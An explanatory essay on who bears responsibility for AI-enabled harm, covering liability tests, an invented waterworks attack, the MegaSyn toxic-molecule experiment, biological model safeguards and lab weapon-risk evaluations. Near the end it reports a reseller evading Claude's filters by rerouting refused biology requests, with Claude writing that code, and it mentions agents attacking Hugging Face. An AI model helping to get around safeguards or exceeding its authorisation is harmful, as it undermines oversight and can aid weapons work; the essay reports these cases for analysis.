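# Responsibility for AI-enabled harm: suppliers of general tools and laboratories that train dangerous models

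## The dispute, the parties and the tests of responsibility

The dispute over responsibility for AI-enabled harm concerns who should answer when someone uses an AI system to injure other people, or when a system causes harm that nobody asked it to cause. Those who might be responsible include the user, the firms and volunteers who supplied parts of the system, and the company that trained its model. Most of the argument is about two kinds of supplier, and many companies are both. A *general-purpose supplier* provides a model, program or library that has many lawful uses, and does not choose what each user does with it. A *frontier laboratory* trains models that are among the most capable available, and its own tests sometimes reveal a *dangerous capability*, an ability that would materially help someone cause severe harm.

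### An invented case

Suppose that Aldine, a laboratory, trains a large language model. Before release, its staff find that the model can write working attacks on the software that runs pumps and valves. They train it to refuse such requests, describe the finding in a public document, and publish the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work. Anyone can now download, run and alter the model, which makes it an *open-weight model*. Bexley, a small software firm, trains it further and sells it as a programming assistant. The extra training removes most of the refusals, but nobody at Bexley checks for this. Corran, a hosting company, runs Bexley's version on its own servers and charges by the hour. To load the weights and do the arithmetic, it uses a free library that volunteers wrote and thousands of unrelated projects use. Drew, a customer of Corran, asks the assistant for help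 attacking a town's waterworks, gets it, and cuts off the water supply for four days, and two hospital patients die.

Real supply chains are similar and often longer. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) list data providers, suppliers of computing power, model developers, hosting services, firms that adapt models and firms that build applications on them. Knowledge is divided along the chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' limits and failure modes but not what people will do with them. Aldine, for example, knew about attacks on waterworks but had never heard of Drew. Users know what they are doing with a model but may not know how it can fail. The firms in between adapt the model for the setting where harm occurs, and they are often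 smaller and less technically able than the developer.

### The positions

Defenders of the general-purpose supplier argue first that Drew chose to commit a crime, while everyone else supplied something with many honest uses. Jeremy Howard made this case in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), a post against a California bill on large models that the governor later vetoed. He argued that a model is general-purpose software like a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, and that its creator can't guarantee harmless use any more than the makers of those tools can. If makers had to pay for users' misdeeds, he wrote, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to make such tools. He proposed regulating high-risk applications instead, in areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure (reprinted in Willison, 2024).

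Legal practice mostly supports Howard's position. Wang and colleagues note that courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes organised by phone, or computer makers for crimes planned on laptops. According to an article in Just Security, criminal law has traditionally targeted whoever operates a technology.

The case against the frontier laboratory starts from Aldine's test results, which gave the company reason to think its model would be useful for wrecking waterworks. A telephone maker has no special reason to think that of telephones, and it doesn't know which calls are criminal. The legal version of this argument, described in an article in Lawfare, is that a company owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a frontier developer that is negligent in developing, storing or releasing a system may have to pay for the physical harm that follows.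 LawAI, a legal research institute, went further in its commentary on the California bill. It argued that because nobody has solved AI safety as a technical problem, lawmakers cannot know which precautions would suffice, and they should make developers bear the risk that their systems cause harm.

One reply to both sides is that the decision to publish the model's weights put the danger within Drew's reach, since neither training the model nor the existence of a general tool hurt anyone in the town. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this on technical grounds, because once weights are public the risk spreads irreversibly and the *safeguards* (refusal training, filters and other measures that limit harmful use) are relatively easy to remove. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released*, a forum post about biological weapons,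 makes the starkest case, which is that above some level of capability, and with today's defences against engineered disease, the expected number of deaths from an open release would be high even if most users were harmless.

An uncomfortable consequence of this reply is that it blames a small developer that publishes a capable model, even if that developer has never run a frontier research programme, but seems to excuse a laboratory that trains a dangerous model and doesn't release it. Keeping a model internal may not be enough to prevent harm. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents attacked the model repository Hugging Face while running mainly on an internal-only research model.

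In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder find the appeal to generality puzzling on reflection, because it is unclear why a technology's good uses should excuse the company that profits from it for the bad ones. They identify six factors that explain when the appeal persuades. The maker of a telephone used in a crime is easy to excuse because it does not know about the crime, adds little to what criminals could do by letter or in person, and could prevent the crime only by cutting off honest callers. These facts usually hold for general-purpose technologies, and they are probably what excuses the maker. Where they don't hold, a long list of honest uses is a much weaker excuse.

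### Generality and known danger

The two groups overlap because current training methods tend to produce breadth and danger together, although they are separate properties of a model. A model that is good at programming in general is also good at the kinds of programming used to break into computer systems. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan ranks foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) among the most general-purpose technologies ever devised. He also cites Anthropic's claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

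A company's name is also a poor guide to its side in the dispute. In July 2026 Microsoft organised a letter defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which signed late. The same month Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

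So it helps to place actors by what they supply and what they know about it.

| Actor | Generality | Known danger | Control after others start using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a machine-learning library | Very high: the code runs almost any model | Very low: the code has no trained abilities of its own | Can fix bugs in later versions |
| Open-weight developer | High | From low to high, depending on the model and on how well the developer tested it | Almost none over copies already downloaded |
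| Chatbot company | High | From low to high, and the company may also learn of one user's plans | Can filter, monitor, suspend accounts and withdraw the model |
| Laboratory testing an unreleased model | High in ability, with no public users yet | Often the highest, since the tests look for danger | Full, if its own containment holds |

The chatbot company is the hardest party to classify. Like a telephone company, it has millions of users who use its service for purposes it never chose, but its chatbot also writes half of each conversation. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) sets out the old distinction between carriers, which transmit other people's words and are not responsible for them, and publishers, which choose their words and are responsible for them. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, reasoning that they express the company's own business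 activity. The ruling weakens the claim that a chatbot company is only a carrier, but it concerned false statements and does not establish that the company is responsible for every crime in which its product played a part.

### The tests

*Causal contribution* is the easiest test to meet. A party contributed if the harm would not have happened, or would have happened differently, without what that party did. The volunteers meet this test because Corran's servers needed their library or one like it. So does everybody else in the chain, which means the test cannot distinguish the parties who are to blame from those who were merely involved.

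*Marginal risk* is the risk that a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. If three other free models would have written the same attack, Aldine's release added little. People disagree about how to make this comparison, as they did in January 2025 after a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, grants that this information was available elsewhere on the internet, but cautions that chatbots exist to make finding things easier and that difficulty sometimes protects people. A fair measure of marginal risk therefore has to include the time and skill that a system saves, as well as the facts it contains.

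*Foreseeability* depends on whether a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected this kind of harm. The answer can change with how broadly the kind is defined. Nobody at Aldine could have foreseen Drew, the town or the date, but an attack on a waterworks was foreseeable enough for the staff to test for it. The same problem arises with *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer did not intend and its instructions forbid. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's suggestion that such failures are foreseeable as a class even when single instances are not. The paper accepts this as a reason to think that developers owe some duty of care, but objects that it does not address the harder problem of how to divide fault among several parties.

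*Actual knowledge* is a narrower test that covers only what a party knew, regardless of what a reasonable person would have expected. Aldine's document proves its knowledge. But if actual knowledge were the only test, Aldine could have protected itself by never investigating, and Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits does discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Foreseeability reduces this incentive, because a reasonable laboratory would have investigated. Some of the incentive remains, because a plaintiff will usually find it easier to show a jury a company's own report than to prove what a report that was never written would have contained.

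*Intent* singles out Drew, the only person in the chain who wanted the water off. It matters most in criminal law and ordinary moral judgement. It is also the test most likely to identify no one when a misaligned system does damage on its own, because then no human wanted the result.

An *intervening act* is a later free choice by someone else that may reduce or end an earlier party's responsibility. Drew's crime is the obvious candidate. But under American legal doctrine, as Mukherjee and Chang discuss in *Operational Agency* (2026), a later act does not displace the earlier party if it falls within the risk that party created. They say that a malicious prompt can displace the developer as the main legal cause, but that a developer who negligently built a tool so easy to exploit may still share liability. Drew's crime therefore protects the volunteers well but Aldine rather poorly, because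 Aldine's staff had written down this risk. Companies in California also cannot plead that the AI acted on its own, because a 2025 statute cited by Ramakrishnan removes that defence.

The last test before control is the *cost of prevention*, in money and in lost benefits. Bexley could have rerun Aldine's refusal tests in an afternoon. Corran could have watched for attack code, with some loss of privacy for its customers. Aldine could have withheld the weights, but every honest user would have lost access along with Drew. The volunteers could have added a filter, but anyone could have deleted it. Defenders of open development emphasize this test. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to state bills that would extend developers' liability to misuse or modification by others, and counts them among reforms that would discourage open releases at the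 frontier.

The tests of responsibility now point to different parties. Actual knowledge points to Aldine, which had the test results. Cost of prevention points to Bexley, which knew less but could have stopped the harm with an afternoon's work. If a court considered only knowledge, it would not hold Bexley responsible, and similar firms would have no reason to run the tests. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) describes present tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) as resting on the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee harm, and suggests that courts can usually cope if at least one of these is clear. In the waterworks case both are fairly clear, and the first points to Drew and the second to Aldine.

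*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) presented mock jurors with a milder conflict of this sort. In one scenario, an editor uploads an author's unpublished manuscript to a chatbot and asks for feedback. The company trains on users' uploads by default, and strangers later extract long passages and post them online. Both the editor and the company seem partly to blame. The editor's upload was the source of the leak, and he could have opted out of training or written the feedback himself. The company did not intend the leak, but it could have asked for consent before training on the manuscript.

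### Responsibility and control

Some people would allocate responsibility entirely by *control*, meaning a party's power to change the outcome. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing project Drupal, does so in *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026). On this view, each party should answer for its own decisions. A model's developer controls training, testing, documentation and release. A repository controls which checks it runs on uploaded files and what it displays about their origin. The builder of a product decides which data and tools the system can reach, what it logs and which actions need a person's approval, and users control whether they deliberately misuse the system.

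He draws a comparison with road safety, where carmakers certify their vehicles against government standards, drivers pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. On this view, the Drupal project is not responsible for a fraudulent website someone builds with its code, but it is responsible for how it handles reports of security holes.

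Buytaert would let a government block a model's release only on clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools, and that blocking it would actually reduce the danger rather than send people to another country or download site. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would.

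The weak point of the principle is that control changes hands. On the day of the attack, Corran could have shut Drew's session down and Aldine could do nothing. Judged by its control that day, Aldine is about as responsible as the volunteers, but on the day of release it was the only party with both the knowledge and the power to act on it. Reed and colleagues cite two legal scholars, Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, for the view that accountability makes sense only where one party has knowledge and control at the same time. Nobody in this chain meets that condition after the weights are released. It would be strange if a company could shed responsibility by deliberately giving up its power to prevent harm. Buytaert avoids this result because he counts release as a controlled decision and accepts that, for a catastrophic model, it may be the last one that matters.

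The principle also gives little guidance on how to divide responsibility. Reed and colleagues would weigh each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, but keep primary responsibility with the regulated firm that uses the AI. China's Supreme People's Court has also combined several tests. According to Jia (2026), in a Chinese-language article on AI-written code, the court ties a user's fault to the user's ability to foresee and control the harm, and raises the provider's duty of care as the system grows more autonomous. Formal methods can turn such factors into percentages, but someone still has to choose the factors.

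### Liability, blame and the duty to prevent

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists its elements in English law as a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting harm and loss. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence is currently the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States. Giving the product away is not, or should not be, a defence. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* traces the idea that open-source developers are immune from liability to an old and discredited rule that protected charities from lawsuits.

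*Strict liability* is liability for harm however much care was taken. If it applied to Aldine, the families of the dead patients would not have to show that publishing the weights was unreasonable. Strict liability gives a developer a reason to find precautions that no court has thought of, because the developer must pay for the harm in any case. Ramakrishnan objects that a developer would pay for the harms of a release but collect only part of its benefits to society, so strict liability could lead it to hold back models that do more good than harm.

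Courts apply a partly strict liability regime to defective products and may or may not extend it to models. Wang and colleagues explain that, under the regime's component-parts doctrine, the supplier of a part is liable only if the part was defective, if building it into the product created a defect, or if the supplier substantially participated in that integration. Applying this rule requires distinguishing the part from the product, but after Bexley's training, Aldine's work and Bexley's can't be cleanly separated in the weights.

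When several parties are at fault, the law also needs a rule about who pays if one of them cannot. Suppose the damage is $10 million and a court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to Drew, 20 to Bexley, 15 to Aldine and 5 to Corran. Drew has no money. Under *several liability*, each party pays only its own share, so the families collect $4 million. Under *joint and several liability*, they may collect the whole $10 million from any one of the parties, and will presumably choose Aldine. If Aldine can then recover $2 million from Bexley and $500,000 from Corran, it pays $7.5 million despite having only 15 per cent of the fault. The rule determines whether the victims or the solvent defendants bear the loss when the criminal cannot pay. In cases of deliberate misuse, this may matter more than how the court divides the fault.

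None of this settles who is morally to blame. A company can be strictly liable even if it did everything right. Conversely, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose carelessness lets its AI sales agent defraud a customer. The developer has behaved badly, but under existing negligence law the customer probably gets nothing, because the duty of care covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Contracts can also separate liability from blame. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's terms now make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can shift financial losses between the provider and its customer, but it doesn't improve the provider's conduct, and the patients in the hospital are not parties to it.

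A *duty to prevent*, by contrast, applies before anyone has been hurt and does not assume that anyone has done wrong. Corran is the least blameworthy of the companies in the story, but only Corran could have cut Drew off during the attack. That is a good reason to require hosting companies to watch for such attacks, even if Corran did nothing wrong.

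## A drug-design model that proposed toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. In March 2022 it published an account of an experiment that hurt nobody and that its scientists meant as a warning. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to explain how somebody might misuse software like its own. "The thought had never previously struck us", the scientists wrote (King's College London, *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons*, 2022).

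The company's program, MegaSyn, generates new molecules and scores them as possible medicines. It normally gives lower scores to molecules it predicts to be poisonous. Sean Ekins, the chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, changed it to favour toxicity instead. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they ran it overnight on a 2015 Mac, and in under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical weapons. Many others were new, and the program predicted that a good number of these would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent. Urbina told the magazine that the work was no different from the company's usual search for drugs.

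### What the experiment left open

Nobody made any of the molecules, and their toxicity was only a prediction. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of drug-design methods, says the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a program and how many candidates it then returns, but not that any particular candidate is poisonous. The program also generated known chemical weapons that were not in its training data, which is some evidence that the scores track real toxicity. This result doesn't show how many of the new molecules would be harmless, unstable or impossible to make.

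Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Radiolab's *40,000 Recipes for Murder* (2022) that the paper was "a little bit too alarmist". She said that scientists who tried to make known agents only slightly more harmful have very often failed. She compared the program's output to a list of ingredients for a cake, which somebody still had to be able to bake. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* urges similar caution, because a promising molecule can fail at many steps in the long process of drug design. But Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University argued in Scientific American that a quick supply of candidates could still speed up work on a weapon.

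These views can be reconciled. An amateur lacks the laboratory and skill to make the molecules, so a longer list of them helps very little. A state with good chemists could use the list, but it could also make well-known chemical weapons without it. The list therefore probably added little risk in either case, at least in 2022, though the risk would grow if new chemicals became easier to make.

### The contributors

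MegaSyn is built on open-source software that anyone can download. The programmers who wrote that software contributed to the result, but they did not know that Urbina would run this search, did not want a list of poisons, and could not recall copies already downloaded. They are in much the same position as the volunteers in the waterworks story, except that their code is about chemistry, so a harmful use is easier to imagine than it is for an arithmetic library.

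The people who compile public toxicity data are a harder case, because they know more about the hazard than anyone else. If knowledge of danger were enough for blame, they would be the most to blame, which seems plainly wrong. Chemists, doctors and regulators need these records to keep poisons away from people, and a drug designer would have trouble recognising a dangerous candidate without them. Aldine's knowledge that its own release would make a new ability available to attackers counted against it, but people who compile a table of known hazards have no special reason to believe that about their work. They could make users register, but most of the burden would fall on people trying to prevent poisoning.

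Urbina and Ekins meet every test. They knew what they were asking for, they could have stopped at any time, and they intended the program to propose poisons. They did not intend anyone to be poisoned, which separates them from a criminal who makes the same change to the program. But good reasons for making the list of molecules would not have excused them if they had left it on a shared drive and someone had used it. Urbina encrypted the list and kept it on a machine with no internet connection, and the team chose not to narrow the results down or test anything. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, thought this was right. He told Scientific American that once they could demonstrate the threat, their obligation was "not to push it any further".

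Companies that make chemicals to order took no part in the experiment but would matter in a real attack. King's College London reports the scientists' complaint that few checks stop such companies from making new and extremely toxic agents. Like the hosting company Corran, they would bear little blame for the design, but they might be the last people able to stop someone from turning it into a weapon.

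Because the useful program and the harmful one differed by a small choice, most of the blame for any harm would fall on whoever made that choice. But a toolmaker who knows how small the choice is can no longer treat misuse as a remote possibility. A court might have decided either way on whether a reasonable developer would have foreseen such misuse before 2022. The company's scientists had not thought of it, despite working with toxicity predictions every day, but the conference organisers had, since they invited a drug-design company to talk about it.

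### What the scientists concluded

Ekins took a strict view of his own responsibility. He told Radiolab that he lost sleep over the experiment and felt that "we shouldn't have done this". When White House officials asked for the list, he refused, as he had refused other scientists. He feared that chemists would pick out the easiest molecules to synthesize and make them, and he did not want to have to say that he was responsible. So he did not think that another person's free choice to make the molecules would clear him, at least if he had given that person the list.

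The team proposed restricting access to the software. People who wanted a model, its code or its data could join a waiting list while someone checked their credentials. Alternatively, a developer could keep the model on its own servers and answer requests through an API, an interface between programs. Ekins suggested that the API could return only molecules with low predicted toxicity and limit how many a user may request. According to *Foundations of Evil*, one of the researchers also said that developers of general-purpose models like the one the team had used should restrict access.

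But the same researchers believed anyone could repeat their experiment with open-source models and public data. If they were right, restricting access to MegaSyn would achieve little on its own. Restrictions would also have to cover open-source programmers, which would burden every academic chemist who relies on free software. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought regulation premature until someone had shown that the technology could readily help build a weapon. Ekins seems to have been drawn to both positions. In a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins recommends limiting access to "tools, knowledge and expertise", but also asks whether people would use restrictions on AI as part of a broader attack on science.

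### Publishing the warning

Urbina told Radiolab, "We could inspire instead of prevent." Newspapers and podcasts around the world covered the article, explaining the idea of misusing drug-design software to would-be poisoners who might not otherwise have thought of it. The team withheld the molecules and some of the details. According to Ekins's slides, the Swiss laboratory behind the conference approved the text before submission, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut details that the team had left in. These cuts could not remove the central idea, because the article had to state it to warn people about it.

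The scientists defended publication by arguing that other people could already do the same thing and perhaps had. If so, silence would mainly have kept honest developers ignorant. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?* Ekins adds that they did not take the decision lightly, and that they wrote the original article with specialists in dual use, meaning work that can serve both good and harmful ends. Ekins lists what followed the article, including a briefing for White House staff, talks to arms-control bodies and a telephone call from the FBI.

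A private briefing could have reached the officials without reaching the poisoners, but other companies and the programmers of open-source tools also needed the warning, and nobody could have briefed all of them in private. If misuse is as easy as the scientists feared, the warning was valuable but publicizing it was risky. Both the value and the risk were smaller if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about the practical obstacles. Ekins was still undecided when he made his slides, in which he credits publication with drawing more people into the subject and then asks, "should it have even happened?"

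Later researchers have faced the same choice. *Risks of AI scientists*, a paper on AI systems that carry out research, argues in its ethics statement that others could already have found the weaknesses it describes and that the benefits of publishing far outweigh the risks. Publication is easier to justify in this case because the team described weaknesses without building or testing any attacks. Still, almost any author can argue that others could have found the same thing, and an author who wants to publish is not the best judge of whether that's true. The outside review of the 2022 article therefore matters more than its authors' good intentions.

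Publication in March 2022 also made it much harder for developers of similar programs to claim that they had never considered misuse. A year later, in *There’s a ‘ChatGPT’ for biology. What could go wrong?*, Ekins, Lentzos and colleagues (2023) extended the warning to programs that design proteins.

### Biological models and the data left out

A biological foundation model learns from DNA or protein sequences roughly as a language model learns from text. Narrower biological models do one job. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, give the example of a model built to predict which mutations would let a virus escape the immune system. The developers of such a model know about the dangerous capability before they train it, because it is the capability they want. A general chatbot's biological abilities, by contrast, emerge without anyone planning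 them. Developers of a narrow model therefore can't defend themselves by saying they built a general tool, although the model may still be worth building, for instance to help design vaccines.

Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, falls in between. Its developers could not list everything it would be able to do, but they could foresee that training it on virus data would make it better at work on viruses, including work that might make a virus more dangerous. They left some of that data out because, as Hanke and colleagues explain, a model does worse on tasks far from its training data. Hanke and colleagues report that the omission weakened Evo 2 on tasks relevant to misuse while preserving its overall function. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes a similar loss in ESM3, a protein model trained without viral proteins.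 Excluding data also takes few resources, and unlike a filter on a company's server, it still has some effect after the developer has published the weights.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 indicates that the effect does not reliably last, because people who modify a released model can restore the missing abilities. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that data filtering alone is insufficient.

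What Evo 2's makers removed still affects who is to blame. Urbina needed only a small edit to make his program propose toxic molecules, whereas someone who restores what was removed from Evo 2 has to set out to do it, so that later choice carries more of the blame. The makers keep some responsibility, though, because they can now foresee that somebody may try.

Most developers of biological models are academics, and few take even this precaution. Hanke and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,100 models in which fewer than 1.5 per cent had any safeguards against misuse, and they know of no legally binding requirement to have them. They also say that most biological models pose no substantial risk, so most need no safeguards. The share of risky models without safeguards is therefore a better measure of the problem than the share of all models without them.

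Hanke and colleagues propose that universities and funders review a model before training if its developers can reasonably expect a dangerous capability or plan to use sensitive data about pathogens. The review would weigh benefits as well as risks, and might recommend leaving data out, vetting users or, in rare cases, not building the model. Review before training suits academic research groups, which have little money for safety tests afterwards and strong reasons to publish quickly. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the proposal, which is that the lead scientist would have to flag the project and might prefer not to.

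Others doubt that universities are the right target. In *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, a critic named Kosal warns that American rules tied to federal funding would mostly affect basic research at universities, which is "likely not the source of most risk". Some of the virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* questioned the danger itself. They said that nature is already better than people at making pathogens more dangerous, and that anyone who wants to misuse biology has good options without AI. These objections are reasons to keep reviews rare and quick, but they don't show that the developer of a model aimed at a dangerous capability bears no responsibility. Some specialists accept this. *Sequence-Based Protein–Protein Interaction Prediction and Its Applications in Drug Discovery*, a review of programs that predict how proteins bind to one another, says that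 academic developers will have to help maintain biosecurity.

If users can put back data that a developer leaves out, the people who produce the data matter more than they did in the drug-design case. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes controls on a narrow set of newly created data and would keep open access as the default for the rest. A laboratory that produces such data knows about it and controls it before anyone else does, unlike the compilers of public toxicity records. These controls would slow some legitimate research and would not affect pathogen data that is already public.

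## Laboratories that report biological-weapon risk in their own models

Since 2025, some developers of large chatbots have reported that their own models might help people make weapons, though they did not set out to build tools for that purpose. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), which describes the model's abilities and test results, the company therefore released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3.

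Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, a rating for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was acting as a precaution.

Both companies reported that they could not rule out a danger, which is weaker than finding one but still enough to make the harm foreseeable. A company that has looked for a particular kind of harm and can't rule it out will struggle to claim later that nobody could have expected it.

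### Two thresholds

In 2026, Anthropic judged its models against two chemical and biological weapons thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A model reaches CB-2 if a much more skilled, well-resourced team could use the model in place of the world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit, and get all the way from designing a new agent to spreading it.

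| Model | Date | What the developer concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out significant help to novices |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Chose to treat it as "High", without definitive evidence |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Chose to treat it as CB-1; judged it short of CB-2, less clearly than earlier models |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Chose to treat it as CB-1, but not as CB-2 |
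| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Judged that it had reached CB-1 but not CB-2 |

Mythos 5 is the most informative entry. Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. The public got Fable 5, which has filters that detect requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own apps, the filters pass these requests to an older model. Only vetted partners got Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair sets out the evidence for and against the CB-2 decision.

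The best evidence that Mythos 5 had reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With only six pairs, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five if every ranking had been equally likely, so the result can't show that they were better. It is some evidence, though, that the specialists no longer had much of an advantage. The evidence would be stronger if other pairs had worked without the model, to measure how large the advantage was to begin with.

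However, testers found that the model rarely proposed anything new to the field, preferred complicated designs to simple ones that were more likely to work, and sometimes carried out plans despite having pointed out their flaws. Anthropic also asked five teams to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan proved to have critical gaps. Nobody built any of the designs, so Anthropic could not tell which would have worked.

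Whether Mythos 5 reached CB-2 is less worrying than Anthropic's judgement that the model could probably speed up expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". A model could do this and still fall short of CB-2, because CB-2 is about replacing specialists and such a team already has them. But responsibility depends on how much the model raises the chance of a catastrophe, and a model could raise it a good deal without replacing anybody.

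In July, Anthropic treated Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2. In September, it said that it held its judgement that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR, a group that published an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, pointed out that most of the case for staying below CB-2 depends on people's verdicts about the model's strategy, ideas and technical advice. Such verdicts are hard to repeat or to compare between models, and the company that collects them would like to release the model.

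### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest harmless equivalent to an experiment in which people use a chatbot to make a weapon, which would be unethical to run. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their tasks imitated the steps a scientist takes to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease.

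Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 had only the internet. The chatbots' safety filters were off. All the participants received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but nobody taught them the biology or told them which materials to use.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference is too small to mean anything, but so few people finished that the trial would probably have missed a moderate benefit from chatbots. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, and calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting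 a doubling of the odds.

Other measures tended to favour the people who had chatbots. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers devised an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that a chatbot makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from some reduction in the success rate to more than a doubling.

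The effect was small even though the chatbots of 2025 already did well on written biology tests. One reason is that they often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which an expert might have noticed but a novice would not. Another is that much laboratory skill is manual and visual. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

The trial bears most directly on the decisions of May and July 2025, because its participants were novices, the group those decisions concerned, and used models of that period, including Claude Opus 4. It suggests that the danger from novices was smaller than the companies feared. It does not show that the precautions were a mistake, since neither company had this result at the time and a 2.5-fold benefit would still have been a good reason for care. A real attacker would also have to find materials and set up a laboratory, which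 the researchers did for their participants. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, funded the trial. Both advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The trial provides very little evidence about the models of 2026 or about experts. Anthropic's later exercises with Mythos 5 had results more favorable to the model, but they were much smaller and took place on paper. In one, seven chemists with doctorates who planned with the model did clearly better than three who used only the internet. That is consistent with the earlier result, since experts can correct a chatbot's mistakes and already have basic laboratory skills.

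### Five reports of possible misuse

Tests can't show how people use a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described five biological cases from the company's own investigations.

The most striking case began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project, planned for a military institute, aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the reseller was back within days. It then changed its software to send other companies' more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code because the reseller had described the change as a fix for excessive refusals.

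In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two weaker ones, and Anthropic thought their help was mainly clerical. A customer of a different reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade immunity. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the filters did not block the work. In the last two cases, researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, mostly for medical purposes. One of them told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which substances were involved.

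Anthropic claims that people used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It does not claim that any of them was making a weapon or that Claude has brought an attack nearer, and it writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It takes the cases as evidence that research groups tied to hostile states do work with both peaceful and military uses, want American models for that work, and get around the controls. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with such institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

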